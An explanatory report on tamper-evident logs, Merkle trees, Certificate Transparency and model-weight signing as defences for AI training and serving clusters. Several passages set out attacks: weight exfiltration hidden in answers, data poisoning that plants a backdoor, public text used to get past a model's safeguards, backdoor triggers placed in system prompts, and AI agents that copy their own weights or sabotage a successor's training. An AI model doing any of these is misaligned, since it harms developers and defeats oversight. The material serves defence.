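# Tamper-evident logging and incident reporting for AI training and serving infrastructure

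## What can be tampered with in AI infrastructure, and what can a log do about it?

Tamper-evident logging means keeping records so that anyone who checks them can detect a later change or deletion. Incident reporting means telling regulators, customers or other companies when something has gone wrong. AI companies need both. They train and run their models on clusters of thousands of chips, which outsiders cannot inspect and staff cannot monitor by eye. If someone copies a model, changes it or stops its training, the machines' records may be the only account of what happened.

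### From data to a running model

A large AI model starts as data, mostly text and code, which a company collects from the public web, buys or commissions. In a training run, thousands of chips process that data, often for weeks. At each step they slightly adjust the model's weights, a very large set of numbers that hold what the model has learned, and exchange the adjustments over fast network links. Every so often the software saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, so that a crash loses hours of work and not the whole run. The finished weights go into storage, and copies go to the machines that answer users' requests, a stage called serving, or inference.

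*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the research organisation RAND, explains why a thief would want the weights above all. It cites training costs of a reported $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, whereas running a model costs under half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words). Someone who has the weights needs only computing power and the model's architecture to run the model, and the structure of the weights may reveal the architecture.

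An attacker can interfere with this path at the links, the stored weights or the training run, by stealing a copy, altering something or stopping work. Security engineers class these as breaches of confidentiality, integrity and availability, respectively. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, argue that integrity gets the least attention of the three because companies already guard against outages, which cost revenue immediately, and RAND's 2024 report covered theft. Outages are usually obvious, but theft and alteration can go unnoticed. A theft leaves the original file in place, and an altered model can still appear to work normally.

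Links are hard to close because a serving cluster has to send data out all day. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a theft that uses this traffic. An attacker who controls a server hides pieces of the weights in the wording of answers that still read normally. In the paper's example, a one-terabyte model could be stolen this way in about a day if nobody checked the answers. An attacker could also alter data on a link, for example by splicing a device into the line between two sites to change a checkpoint in transit. To cause disruption, an attacker only needs to flood a data centre with traffic, which is called a denial-of-service attack.

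RAND counted at least one theft of stored weights, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently, and pointed to press reports about models from Meta in 2023 and Mistral in 2024. Among alterations to stored weights, Banerjee and Aarne worry most about an attacker training a poisoned version of the model elsewhere and replacing the real file with it. They worry less about cruder changes, such as adding random noise to the weights, because developers log a measure of the model's error at every checkpoint and would notice a sudden jump. An extortionist who encrypts a company's checkpoints and their backups would disrupt its work without taking or subtly changing anything.

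Someone stealing from a training run may be after the method. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) notes that a few lines of code or a short conversation can be enough to leak a valuable technique. No limit on outgoing traffic would catch such a leak.

Attackers alter a training run mainly through its data, and the evidence is strongest for this kind of tampering. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment by Anthropic researchers in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a trigger phrase switches on) in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They also report a case outside the laboratory from 2025, in which a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories, the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 took it in during training, and users could then get past the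 model's safeguards. An attacker can also disrupt a rival's run without crashing it, by slipping bugs or inefficiencies into the training software. The run becomes slower and more expensive, and the rival may put it down to bad luck.

### What a log can and cannot show

A log lists events in the order they happened, recording, for example, which account opened a file, from which machine, and when. Investigations of break-ins, such as the one in 2026 at Hugging Face, a company that hosts models for others, start from logs, so attackers have good reason to edit them.

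Two tools make such edits visible. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from every byte of a file; in practice, any change to the file changes the fingerprint. A signer produces a digital signature with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the secret key was used to sign exactly this data. The signature is not evidence that the signer was honest or that nobody had stolen the key. Both tools work on models as well as logs. Banerjee and Aarne see signed checkpoints, checked at each stage of development, as the most promising defence against a swap.

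A tamper-resistant log relies on a barrier strong enough that an attacker can hardly change the entries, such as a one-way cable that carries each entry to a separate machine. In a tamper-evident log, an attacker may be able to change an entry, but the change can be detected because hashes (now usually arranged in a Merkle tree) tie every entry to a single value. Detection requires someone outside the attacker's reach to already hold that value and compare the log against it. An operator can make a log both tamper-resistant and tamper-evident.

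Neither property guarantees that an entry is true, because protection begins only when the machine writes the entry, and a machine under an attacker's control can write a false one or none at all. Data poisoning can also look normal in a log. DeepSeek's training system fetched Pliny's text the same way it fetched everything else, without a break-in, so even a flawless log would have shown nothing unusual. But a company that logged the hashes and origins of its training data can later find what it took in.

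FAI's *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, a gap analysis from an American think tank, says that monitoring methods that work in ordinary corporate networks may not keep up with the data rates of an AI cluster. It also warns that lost computing time complicates the decision to contain an incident. When an alarm is ambiguous, the operator has to weigh a possible intruder against the certain cost of idle chips.

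An alarm is usually ambiguous, because detecting an event is a different task from proving who caused it. RAND recommends that companies keep a read-only reference copy of all security-relevant software, a "gold image", and frequently compare the running software with it. A mismatch may mean a breach, or it may mean that an engineer made a mistake. The detector that Rinberg and colleagues built to catch weights hidden in a model's answers also reacts to any departure from expected behaviour, including software bugs. They consider this an advantage, since one system then serves both security and reliability, but an investigator still has to find out what caused the alarm.

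### Who or what might be behind it

The most common explanation for a damaged checkpoint or a failed run is an accidental fault, such as a failing chip, a corrupted disk, a bug, or a typo in a configuration file. An investigator who doesn't consider this possibility will mistake accidents for attacks.

An insider is an employee or contractor with legitimate access. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights, recalled a Google engineer who had taken more than 500 documents on chip design the year before. Criminal groups want money, so they are plausible thieves and extortionists. Banerjee and Aarne rank them low as suspects for alteration, because a backdoored model earns little compared with ransomware or stolen data. They considered a gang that biases a model used by financial firms for trading and then bets on the result, but judged the likely profit too small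 for the technical effort and risk. Banerjee and Aarne consider states the most likely to alter a model. States have the money, the patience and a record of similar sabotage against industrial control systems, but fear that the victim will identify them is part of what holds them back.

The newest concern is tampering by the model itself. An AI agent, meaning a model that acts on computer systems over many steps, may copy its own weights out or interfere with the training of its successor without being told to. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) classes such models as a distinct form of insider threat. The draft does not yet contain measures specific to this threat, on the grounds that defences against it overlap substantially with defences against states.

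These categories overlap. A state can recruit an employee or steal an employee's password, and an agent acts through an account that some person or system gave it. The log entry looks the same in all these cases because it names only an account. Identifying the person, government or program behind the account requires other evidence.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND's scale is the usual way to describe how strong an attacker a company can withstand. To build it, RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal model weights. The experts helped rate how feasible each one is for five classes of attacker. RAND then defined a security level (SL) for each class and generally placed each countermeasure at the lowest level whose attackers could carry out the attack it counters. Each level includes the countermeasures from all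 lower levels.

| Level | Attackers it should withstand | What it adds on records |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and attacks aimed at nobody in particular | A log of which account opened the weights, and when |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Records of all sensitive interactions, in a store that accepts new entries but no edits; reports of severe breaches to law enforcement |
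| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | Staff who sample the records, software that looks for anomalies, frequent comparison with the gold image |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies | Hardware that prevents edits to the monitoring logs; an alert for any communication outside known patterns |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Supervised access for everyone and rigorous device inspections, on top of the SL4 logs |

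The definitions are cautious. A system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" its attackers, and one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of them. RAND said in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5.

Up to SL2, security aims mostly to keep outsiders out, and RAND explicitly excludes insiders from the SL2 threat model, although they are among the biggest risks to a system at that level. The role of logs changes from SL3 on, because a company must assume that attackers already have access it did not expect. They may work there, know a flaw that the software's maker has not found, or have studied the system longer than its developers. Access controls can't stop people who already have access, but logs can still reveal suspicious patterns in what they do, such as activity at an unusual hour, access to too many files, or a transfer that fits no known task. Attackers may not need force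 to get such access. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a commentary from spring 2026, reports that in April an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had released only to selected users.

People who are already inside can also reach the logs, which explains the order of the table's last column. A plain access log is enough against amateurs. A log that blocks edits guards against an intruder who tries to erase their tracks, as long as the intruder does not control the software that blocks them. At SL4, RAND no longer trusts software for this and suggests one-way connections to a separate, otherwise isolated network. Logs also deter misuse, and RAND's SL3 measures include telling employees that the company monitors their interactions with the weights.

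The scheme covers only the theft of weights, not integrity or availability, though RAND remarks that companies could extend the gold image to integrity. The experts agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels, with views ranging from the SL3 measures stopping every attacker to no system being able to seriously hinder a top state operation. RAND says the measures are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, and developers borrow from them selectively. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company that aligns its levels with RAND's goals and principles but expressly not with the concrete measures. A company that says it is at "SL3" has therefore told readers which attackers it means to stop, but not necessarily what logs it keeps.

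RAND's five definitions still stand as it published them. A revision in June 2024 corrected formatting and added acknowledgements and an item in an appendix, and the larger changes have come as extensions:

- The *SL5 Standard* of March 2026, a preliminary draft by a non-profit task force, widens the aim of the top level from theft to integrity and availability, and requires encrypted links between sites. It describes the adversary as the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion.
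- Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, writing for RAND in July 2026, set up five parallel levels for research secrets.
- Guo and Tomlinson (2026), in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft from the US standards institute NIST, analyse threats and security gaps in AI data centres. NIST took comments on it until 25 September 2026.
- The agenda of a workshop at NIST (2026) lists a talk from RAND under the title "RAND SL3 Standard", so a firmer version of the middle level may follow.

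In May 2025, Thiergart estimated that most leading developers were between SL2 and SL3, but called this a personal assessment. A year later, *Closing the AI Security Gap* put them at roughly SL3. Neither estimate is based on a public audit. If they are about right, the leading companies can probably stop criminals and disgruntled staff, but cannot count on stopping a state.

### From the record to the bill

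Some interference will therefore succeed, and a company's ability to respond depends on what it has prepared beforehand. It has to record what its machines do, detect the event in those records, report it to those with a right or a need to know, attribute it to a cause, and settle who compensates whom. Reporting comes before attribution because other companies with the same weakness need the warning long before anyone has established the cause. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts ranked information and incident sharing as the field's second most important task, after a national deterrence strategy, although the scores came from a workshop of only 14 people. Compensation comes last because an insurer or a court will want to know what happened, and often who did it, before anyone pays.

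## How does a log show that it has been altered?

Engineers can link a log's entries with a chain or a tree of hashes, and the choice determines how much work it takes to check the log.

### Chaining the entries

The simplest design is a hash chain. For each new entry, the logging software computes

hₜ = H(entryₜ, hₜ₋₁)

where H is a hash function such as SHA-256, hₜ₋₁ is the hash stored with the previous entry, and h₀ is a fixed starting value. Suppose entry 3 of a cluster's log records that the account "svc-backup" read a weight file at 02:14. The hash h₃ depends on that text, h₄ depends on h₃, and so on up to the newest hash. A single changed character in entry 3 therefore changes every hash from h₃ onwards.

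If an intruder changes the account name in entry 3 but leaves the stored hashes alone, the change is easy to catch because the entry no longer matches its hash. A more careful intruder also recomputes h₃ and every later hash, which takes seconds for a log of a few million entries. The forged chain is then consistent, so the operator has to keep sending the newest hash somewhere an intruder cannot reach and later compare the log against those copies.

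### Keys that the machine erases

Schneier and Kelsey (1998), in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, added a secret that changes with every entry. The logging machine starts with a key, A₀, which it shares with a trusted machine elsewhere. For each entry j, the logging machine then does three things:

1. It extends the hash chain to cover the new entry.
2. It uses the key Aⱼ to compute a checksum of the new chain hash, which nobody can produce without that key, and stores it beside the entry.
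3. It computes the next key, Aⱼ₊₁ = H(Aⱼ), and overwrites Aⱼ.

An intruder who takes over after entry 500 finds A₅₀₁ in memory and can write anything from then on. To rewrite entry 300, they would need A₃₀₀, which no longer exists on the machine and cannot be computed from A₅₀₁ because H is one-way. The trusted machine can still derive A₃₀₀ by hashing A₀ 300 times, and can check every entry this way. The logging machine also encrypts each entry with a key derived from Aⱼ, so the intruder cannot read the old entries either.

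The intruder can still delete entries, but removing any from the middle breaks the chain, and the intruder lacks the keys to repair it. A log that ends early is harder to interpret because a crash would look similar, so the machine writes a closing entry when it finishes a log properly. An intruder cannot forge that entry at an earlier point, so a log that ends without one is suspect.

The scheme depends on the machine erasing each key. An intruder who arrives just before step 3 can forge the latest entry, and a snapshot of the machine's memory may preserve old keys. Anyone who holds A₀ can forge the whole log. A company that fears only intruders can accept that risk, but a regulator or insurer who doubts the company itself needs a design without a shared secret.

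Schneier and Kelsey also proposed that machines regularly exchange their current chain hashes and log what they receive. To change one machine's history unnoticed, an intruder would then have to change the logs of other machines too, and a training cluster may have thousands of machines.

### A Merkle tree of eight entries

*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) assumes that the operator of the log may be dishonest. The operator therefore has to prove good behaviour to auditors, at least one of whom must be honest. These proofs are shorter and faster to check with a Merkle tree than with a hash chain, where an auditor checking one old entry needs every link between it and the newest hash.

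Take a log with eight entries, e0 to e7. In e0 a training job starts, in e2 it saves a checkpoint, in e5 the account svc-backup reads the weight file, and in e7 another job starts. The software hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs until one value is left:

```
                    root
              /              \
           c0                  c1
         /    \              /    \
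       b0      b1          b2      b3
      /  \    /  \        /  \    /  \
     a0  a1  a2  a3      a4  a5  a6  a7
     |   |   |   |       |   |   |   |
     e0  e1  e2  e3      e4  e5  e6  e7
```

*RFC 9162* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, 2021), a specification from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), defines how to compute each hash. The hash of entry e5 is a5 = H(0, e5), and the hash of the pair a4 and a5 is b2 = H(1, a4, a5). The leading 0 or 1 prevents a forger from passing off a pair of hashes as an entry.

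Now suppose an auditor holds the root and wants proof that e5 is in the log. The operator sends the entry and three hashes, a4, b3 and c0. The auditor computes:

1. a5 = H(0, e5)
2. b2 = H(1, a4, a5)
3. c1 = H(1, b2, b3)
4. root = H(1, c0, c1)

If the result equals the root that the auditor already holds, e5 is in the log at that position. This is an inclusion proof, and the auditor can check it without seeing the other seven entries. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. A billion entries is slightly less than 2³⁰, so a proof takes thirty hashes, or 960 bytes with SHA-256.

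A consistency proof shows that the operator has only added entries since an earlier root. Suppose the auditor saved the root, H(1, c0, b2), when the log had six entries. The operator now sends c0, b2 and b3. The auditor recomputes the old root from c0 and b2, and the new root, H(1, c0, H(1, b2, b3)), from all three. If these match the saved root and the log's current root, the first six entries are unchanged. If the operator had rewritten e5 in the meantime, b2 would be different, and no set of hashes would produce both roots.

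Crosby and Wallach measured the tree's performance by replaying four million log entries from thirteen servers in their department twenty times, for a total of 80 million. Proving that a random entry was present took about 3 kilobytes, compared with 800 megabytes for a hash chain. A single processor core of the time logged 1,750 events per second and spent 83% of its time on signatures. It could have logged 10,500 per second if the signing were done elsewhere. The tree roughly doubled the storage, adding 13.6 gigabytes to 14 gigabytes of entries. The software generated 8,600 proofs per second for recent entries, but only 32 per second for entries scattered across the whole log, because it had to fetch data from disk. On these figures, even a large cluster should easily be able to log job starts, logins and reads of weight files, but probably not every network packet.

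An investigator usually wants every entry of one kind, such as all reads of the weights, but an operator could prove that each entry it hands over is in the log while withholding others. Crosby and Wallach dealt with this by attaching a label to each node of the tree that shows whether any entry below it has a given tag. The operator returns the tagged entries along with the labels of the branches it left out, and the auditor checks that none of those branches contains a tagged entry. The same labels let an operator delete old entries under a retention rule and prove that it deleted nothing else. In one test, they simulated removing about 98% of the log, keeping only the entries from a single machine, and the tree shrank to 2.3% of its former size.

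### Tree heads, split views and witnesses

Operators sign a log's root together with the number of entries, and usually the time, so that they cannot later disown it. This signed tree head commits the operator to the log's exact contents at that size. Two signed heads from one log with the same size but different roots are evidence that the operator signed two conflicting versions of the log, unless someone stole the signing key.

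A dishonest operator can get around this by keeping two logs. Suppose a company has lost its weights. It shows its own investigators a log in which svc-backup reads the weight file, and shows the regulator a log in which e5 is a routine health check. Both logs have valid signatures and proofs. The regulator could keep checking proofs and find nothing wrong unless they compared tree heads with someone who had seen the other log. Laurie and colleagues concede that their auditing methods do not catch such a split view, and that users have to treat each log as a trusted third party.

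Independent parties called witnesses compare a log's tree heads. Each witness stores the latest head it has accepted from the log. When the operator sends a new head with a consistency proof, the witness checks the proof against the stored head and, if the proof is valid, adds its own signature to the new head. Readers accept only heads that enough witnesses have signed. Witnesses do not need to see the entries, so an AI company could use them without revealing what jobs it runs.

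Suppose readers accept a head only if at least N of the M witnesses they know have signed it. Two conflicting heads need 2N signatures between them, so at least 2N − M witnesses must have signed both. An honest witness refuses to do this. With five witnesses and a threshold of three, one dishonest witness is enough for a split view. With a threshold of four, a split view takes three dishonest witnesses, but readers get no new valid heads if two of the five go offline.

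The arithmetic works only if the witnesses are independent. transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* describes a network of 15 ArmoredWitness devices, small machines hosted by trusted people around the world, and treats them as one party because a single team operates them. Software can also miscount confirmations. Docker Scout's *CVE-2026-49834* describes a flaw in a library for verifying software signatures. Even if a user required confirmations from several logs, one compromised log could supply them all.

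Some companies already let outsiders check their logs. *Auditing Key Transparency* (Galicer, Meunier and Lewi) describes how Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, audits the log in which WhatsApp records its users' encryption keys. For other operators, *CLL*, an IETF draft from August 2026, describes a log whose operator signs its own checkpoints and sends them to outside witnesses.

A public blockchain can do part of a witness's job. The operator puts each root into a transaction, and thousands of computers store the transactions in one agreed order. Nobody has to choose witnesses, and the record can outlast the company. But the network stores whatever hash the operator pays to record, without checking that the new root extends the old one. Unless all readers know where to look, an operator could record two series of roots and direct some readers to one and some to the other. Confirmation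 on Bitcoin usually takes between ten minutes and an hour, whereas a witness can sign within seconds, so witnesses are better for a cluster that issues a new tree head every minute. Recording an occasional root on a blockchain is a cheap backup in case the witnesses collude or shut down. Crosby and Wallach suggested using a newspaper for a similar purpose.

### Certificate Transparency

The largest deployment of these ideas protects websites. When a browser connects to a site, the site sends a certificate, a signed statement that a particular key belongs to that domain. Companies called certificate authorities sign these statements, and any authority a browser trusts can generally sign for any domain.

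In June 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), the security firm Fox-IT's investigation report, reports that the intruder reached all eight servers that managed certificates and issued at least 531 false ones. Someone used a false certificate for Google's domains to intercept the traffic of roughly 300,000 users, almost all in Iran. DigiNotar detected the breach on 19 July and soon believed the breach was contained, but the Google certificate was still valid when a copy appeared in public on 28 August.

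DigiNotar generally kept its logs on the same servers that were attacked, and Fox-IT found evidence that the logs had been tampered with. Investigators could still use suspicious entries as hints, but they could conclude nothing from the absence of such entries. Nobody could list all the false certificates, so nobody could rely on the genuine ones either. *Operation Black Tulip*, a paper from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, records that the attack drove DigiNotar into bankruptcy.

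The breach prompted the development of Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that now works roughly as follows:

1. Before issuing a certificate, an authority submits its contents to several logs, which different organisations run.
2. Each log returns a signed receipt, and the authority usually embeds the receipts in the certificate.
3. Major browsers reject a certificate without receipts from at least two logs.
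4. Monitors download all new entries, recompute the root, and alert domain owners to certificates they may not have ordered.

Certera's *Chrome Policy Update 2026* reports that Google's Chrome browser has also required authorities to log every certificate since 15 June 2026.

The logs grew faster than their designers expected. Aas (2025) explains in *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* why Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate authority, gave up the original 2013 design. Its logs cost nearly a million dollars a year, mostly because they kept their entries in large databases. They also issued a receipt immediately but added the certificate later, with a deadline of usually 24 hours that operators sometimes missed. According to *Retiring DigiCert Log Server (aka "CT1") in Chrome*, for seven days in January 2022 browsers could have accepted receipts for entries that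 no monitor could see.

Newer logs add the certificate first and issue the receipt afterwards. They store the tree as small fixed files, called tiles, that any ordinary file server can deliver. Feisty Duck, a publisher of security newsletters, puts the running cost of the first such log at about $10,000 a year. Anyone planning a log for AI infrastructure can use the existing code and much of the experience. The next step may be IETF's *Merkle Tree Certificates* (2025), a draft design in which the certificate contains an inclusion proof and signatures from outside parties who check the log.

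In *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK*, Ayer (2021) credits Certificate Transparency with exposing several untrustworthy certificate authorities, which browsers then stopped trusting. Before the public logs existed, wrongly issued certificates usually went unnoticed.

Monitoring of public certificate logs has also failed. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian authority Fina issued twelve certificates without permission for 1.1.1.1, the address of a Cloudflare service that millions of devices use to look up websites. Fina said they were for internal testing. The certificates were in the public logs, but Cloudflare, which runs both a log and a monitoring service, did not notice for a year and a half. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) gives three reasons. Its system did not raise alerts for certificates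 issued to IP addresses, its filters could not handle the volume of legitimate certificates, and the resulting noise had kept it from turning on alerts for all its domains. Outsiders spotted the certificates in September 2025, and Cloudflare's staff misjudged the first two reports they received. Cloudflare found no evidence of abuse. It called the detection lucky because Fina could have left the certificates out of the logs, since most software that uses the service does not require logging.

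Logs also fail, mostly by accident. In June 2021 Ayer's monitor found that the entries of a log called Yeti 2022 no longer produced the root that its operator had signed. Ayer took the correct hash of the suspect entry and flipped one bit at a time until the result matched a hash in the tree, which showed that a single bit had changed, probably because of a hardware fault or a cosmic ray. The operator could not repair the log, because that would have required finding a certificate that hashes to the corrupted value. *Retiring DigiCert Yeti2022 Log in Chrome* (O'Brien, 2021) announced the log's retirement. Web users noticed nothing, because their certificates also carried receipts from other logs.

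Ayer's *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures* (2025) lists 23 failures since 2016, 16 of which ended the log. In four of them, the log had signed inconsistent tree heads, as it would in a split view. The causes were a reused key, a botched database recovery and, in two logs, a test system connected to live data. Ayer traced only one of the 23 failures to a security compromise. However, a successful split view would not appear in such a list, and Kong (2026) argues in *CTng* that Certificate Transparency remains vulnerable to that attack.

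### Where tamper evidence stops

A tamper-evident log protects a false entry just as it protects a true one, so detecting a false entry requires a second record from a machine the intruder doesn't control. For example, if an intruder makes a machine log a read of the model weights as "routine backup", the storage server may have its own record of the read, and the scheduler's log may show that no backup was due. Logs of model requests can provide a similar cross-check. Remote attestation, in which hardware signs a statement about the software it is running, makes it harder for an intruder to replace the logging software without being noticed.

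The hashes cannot reveal an event that nobody logged, because they link the entries before and after it as usual. Operators can make some omissions visible by numbering events at their source, or by having every machine write an entry at fixed intervals even when nothing happens. A missing number or scheduled entry shows that logging stopped, but not what happened in the meantime.

An intruder can change the newest entries undetected until someone else has received a tree head that covers them. If a company publishes tree heads on the hour, an intruder who takes over the log at 02:14 can delete or rewrite everything since 02:00. For certificate logs with a 24-hour delay, Laurie and colleagues put the worst case at double the delay, so a false certificate could be in use for two days before anyone could audit it. Publishing more often shortens this period and adds little overhead. Crosby and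 Wallach's prototype signed a new root for every event, and they estimated that signing one for every sixteen events would let it handle about 17,000 events per second.

Having each machine send its entries immediately to a separate log host shrinks the window further, because an intruder then has to break into a second system to change them. Ideally, that system has different administrators and passwords. Schneier and Kelsey considered their erased keys unnecessary wherever a fast, reliable connection to a trusted machine is always available. Machines in a cluster usually have such a connection, but the keys are still useful when it fails.

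A Merkle tree can show that an entry has changed, but its hashes cannot preserve the original text. Write-once storage can keep a copy of that text. Schneier and Kelsey point out that no cryptographic method can prevent deletion, and they recommend hardware such as write-once discs or a paper printout. The finished parts of a Merkle tree never change, so an operator can also write them to write-once storage as the log grows.

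These methods reveal tampering only if someone checks the tree heads. An operator who knows that no one will examine a particular head can alter the entries beneath it without being caught. Auditors can check a sample of heads, as long as the operator can't predict which ones. An auditor who checks one head in ten at random has a 90% chance of missing a single false head, but only about a 0.5% chance of missing all of fifty. Certificate logs have many readers with a reason to check them, because a wrongly issued certificate can harm any domain owner. The internal log of an AI cluster has few readers, and most of them work for the company that runs it.

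## How can changes to stored model weights be detected?

A company can detect a changed weight file much as it detects a changed log entry, by comparing the file's hash with an earlier hash that it signed or stored where an attacker couldn't alter it.

### From many files to one signature

Developers usually split the weights of a large model across many files, called shards. A one-terabyte model might consist of 200 shards of five gigabytes each, plus a configuration file that describes the architecture and a tokenizer file that specifies how to turn text into numbers. Tampering with any of these files can change how the model behaves.

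In April 2025 Google, the chipmaker NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer released the first stable version of a free library that signs all these files as a unit. They built it within the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body. Two months later Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, set out the signature format separately, so that programmers can implement it in other languages. The documentation of Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), a later release of the library, describes how signing works:

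1. The library hashes every file. It can also hash a large file in pieces, which allows several processor cores to share the work.
2. It writes each file's path and hash into a list, the manifest.
3. It signs the manifest and saves it with the signature in a small separate file. The weights themselves stay as they are.

For the example model, the manifest might begin like this, with the hashes shortened:

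```
config.json            4e1f...
tokenizer.json         b07a...
weights-001-of-200     93c2...
weights-002-of-200     d85e...
```

One signature covers all 202 files. Before loading the model, the receiving machine checks the signature, hashes the files again and compares the results with the manifest. A changed, missing or swapped shard produces a mismatch. By default, the library skips files belonging to the version-control system Git, so it would not detect changes to them.

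A processor core that hashes one gigabyte per second takes about 17 minutes to hash a terabyte of weights. Sixteen cores take about one minute if the storage can deliver the data that fast. Google recommends checking the model whenever someone uploads it to a hub, selects it for deployment or starts another training run from it.

### Whose signature is it?

Anyone can create a key and sign a model, so the person checking must specify whose signature they expect. In OpenSSF's podcast interview *Signing the Future* (July 2026), Maruseac gives the example of Meta's Llama models on Hugging Face. Meta publishes the real ones, but security researchers have uploaded malicious models under similar names to show that a name is not enough.

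A company can sign a model with its own long-lived key, but it then has to guard that key for years. The library's developers instead recommend Sigstore, a set of free signing services. The model's developer or the training job logs in through a provider such as Google, GitHub or Microsoft. Sigstore then issues a certificate that ties this identity to a key and lasts just long enough to sign one model. The signature and certificate go into a public log with the same kind of Merkle tree that protects website certificates. Anyone who verifies the model also checks an inclusion proof from this log.

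Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* says the log helps stop a rogue insider from releasing a model in the company's name. This works only if the company monitors the log, and the Fina certificates show how long an unexpected entry can sit in a public log before anyone reacts. A company could also give different users different models by signing and logging both, and each user would see a valid proof. Google's claim that the log rules out such split views is therefore too strong.

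A signature, like a log, cannot reveal problems that occurred before it was made, and Google's guarantee holds only if nobody has compromised the training infrastructure.

### Signing has spread faster than checking

NVIDIA signs the models in its public catalogue and, according to Sigstore, has done so since July 2025. Kaggle, a website for sharing data and models, has worked with the developers to sign models on upload and verify them on its own servers. Red Hat's *Release Notes* list the signing and verifying of AI models as a "technology preview", meaning a feature for customers to try out. Version 1.1.1 of the library, from October 2025, is still labelled "alpha". In July 2026, Maruseac expected version 1.2 to be released soon.

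Users are still mostly responsible for checking a model's signature themselves. Maruseac hopes that PyTorch and JAX, the main software frameworks for running models, will one day reject any model whose signature fails verification. Some users verify a model once after downloading it, then keep it in storage that blocks edits and never check it again, so from then on they rely on the storage rather than the signature. A developer that keeps its weights secret can run a private copy of Sigstore, but then only its own staff can monitor the log.

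For version 2, the working group wants to put other signed statements about a model into the same file, such as a test score or a statement that one model is a compressed copy of another. Each statement currently needs its own file, so a model with a long history could come with dozens of files. An early proposal would have given each statement a line in one document, but Maruseac pointed out that someone could delete a line. The statements would need something like a log's hash chain to reveal the deletion.

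If these records become common, they could also speed up incident response. Maruseac describes feeding them into a database that can list every model in use that was trained on a particular bad dataset.

### What happens after loading

A load-time check verifies a file only as it was when the software hashed it. If the software hashes a shard and then reopens it to load it, an attacker can swap the shard in between. The software can avoid this by loading the same bytes it hashed.

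Once loaded, the weights stay in the serving chips' memory, possibly for weeks. An intruder who controls the server could change them there, and the signed file on disk would still pass every check. Users could not detect the change from the answers alone. Sharif notes in a draft submitted to the IETF that no production system signs each answer in a way that ties it to a particular model version.

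Banerjee and Aarne propose that operators periodically check whether the models they are serving match reference hashes. If an attacker uses altered weights for 20 minutes, one check at a random moment each hour has roughly a one-in-three chance of catching them, and more frequent checks raise that chance. If checks happen at fixed times, the attacker can restore the original weights shortly before each one.

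Checking loaded weights is also harder than checking files, because serving software often splits the weights across several chips or stores each number with fewer bits to save memory. The bytes then no longer match the manifest, so the operator needs a second set of reference hashes for the converted weights and a record of the conversion.

A more serious problem is that the hashing program runs on the server under suspicion, so an intruder can make it return the expected hash. The operator can ask for a hash of the weights combined with a fresh random number, which prevents the intruder from reusing an old hash. But an intruder who keeps a clean copy of the weights can still compute the correct hash. Banerjee and Aarne would ideally run the check through a hardware-enforced channel.

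Unauthorized changes to weights are harder to detect during training, because the weights change at every step and there is no stable hash to compare them with. A full record of each step would include the weights, the batch of data and the random seeds, and storage would probably be a major bottleneck. For a one-terabyte model trained over 100,000 steps, copies of the weights alone would fill 100 petabytes.

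### Who approved the model, and what did they test?

Matching hashes show that a server is running a particular file, but not that anyone authorised it. Banerjee and Aarne want several people to authorise each deployment and an independent check to confirm that the deployed model is the checkpoint they authorised. Logs should record who approved the deployment, what testing was done and how the model is supposed to behave.

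A log entry could contain the hash of the manifest, the names of two approvers, the test results and the intended use. Banerjee and Aarne also want developers to test every checkpoint automatically and keep signed records of its data sources, training settings and results. After an incident, an investigator could then tell whether the company had deployed a model that passed its tests but still misbehaved, or one that nobody had tested.

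The approval should cover more than the weights. Banerjee and Aarne warn that an attacker could leave the weights unchanged but replace the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model) with one that contains the trigger for a backdoor. OpenSSF plans to sign the instruction files that AI agents use, and Maruseac expects this to take little work because the library already treats a model as a folder of files.

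Banerjee and Aarne admit that many of their measures would slow developers down, and that companies are unlikely to adopt these measures until they are easier to use. If staff find an approval process tedious, the two approvers can also start approving changes without reviewing them, and the log would look the same as if they had.

### A substituted checkpoint

Suppose a company finishes training a model on Monday. It signs the checkpoint, two people approve it, and the approval log records the hash of the checkpoint's manifest. A witness countersigns the log's tree head that evening. At 03:10 on Wednesday, an intruder with write access to the storage replaces all 200 shards with those of a poisoned model of the same size. On Thursday the servers restart and try to load it.

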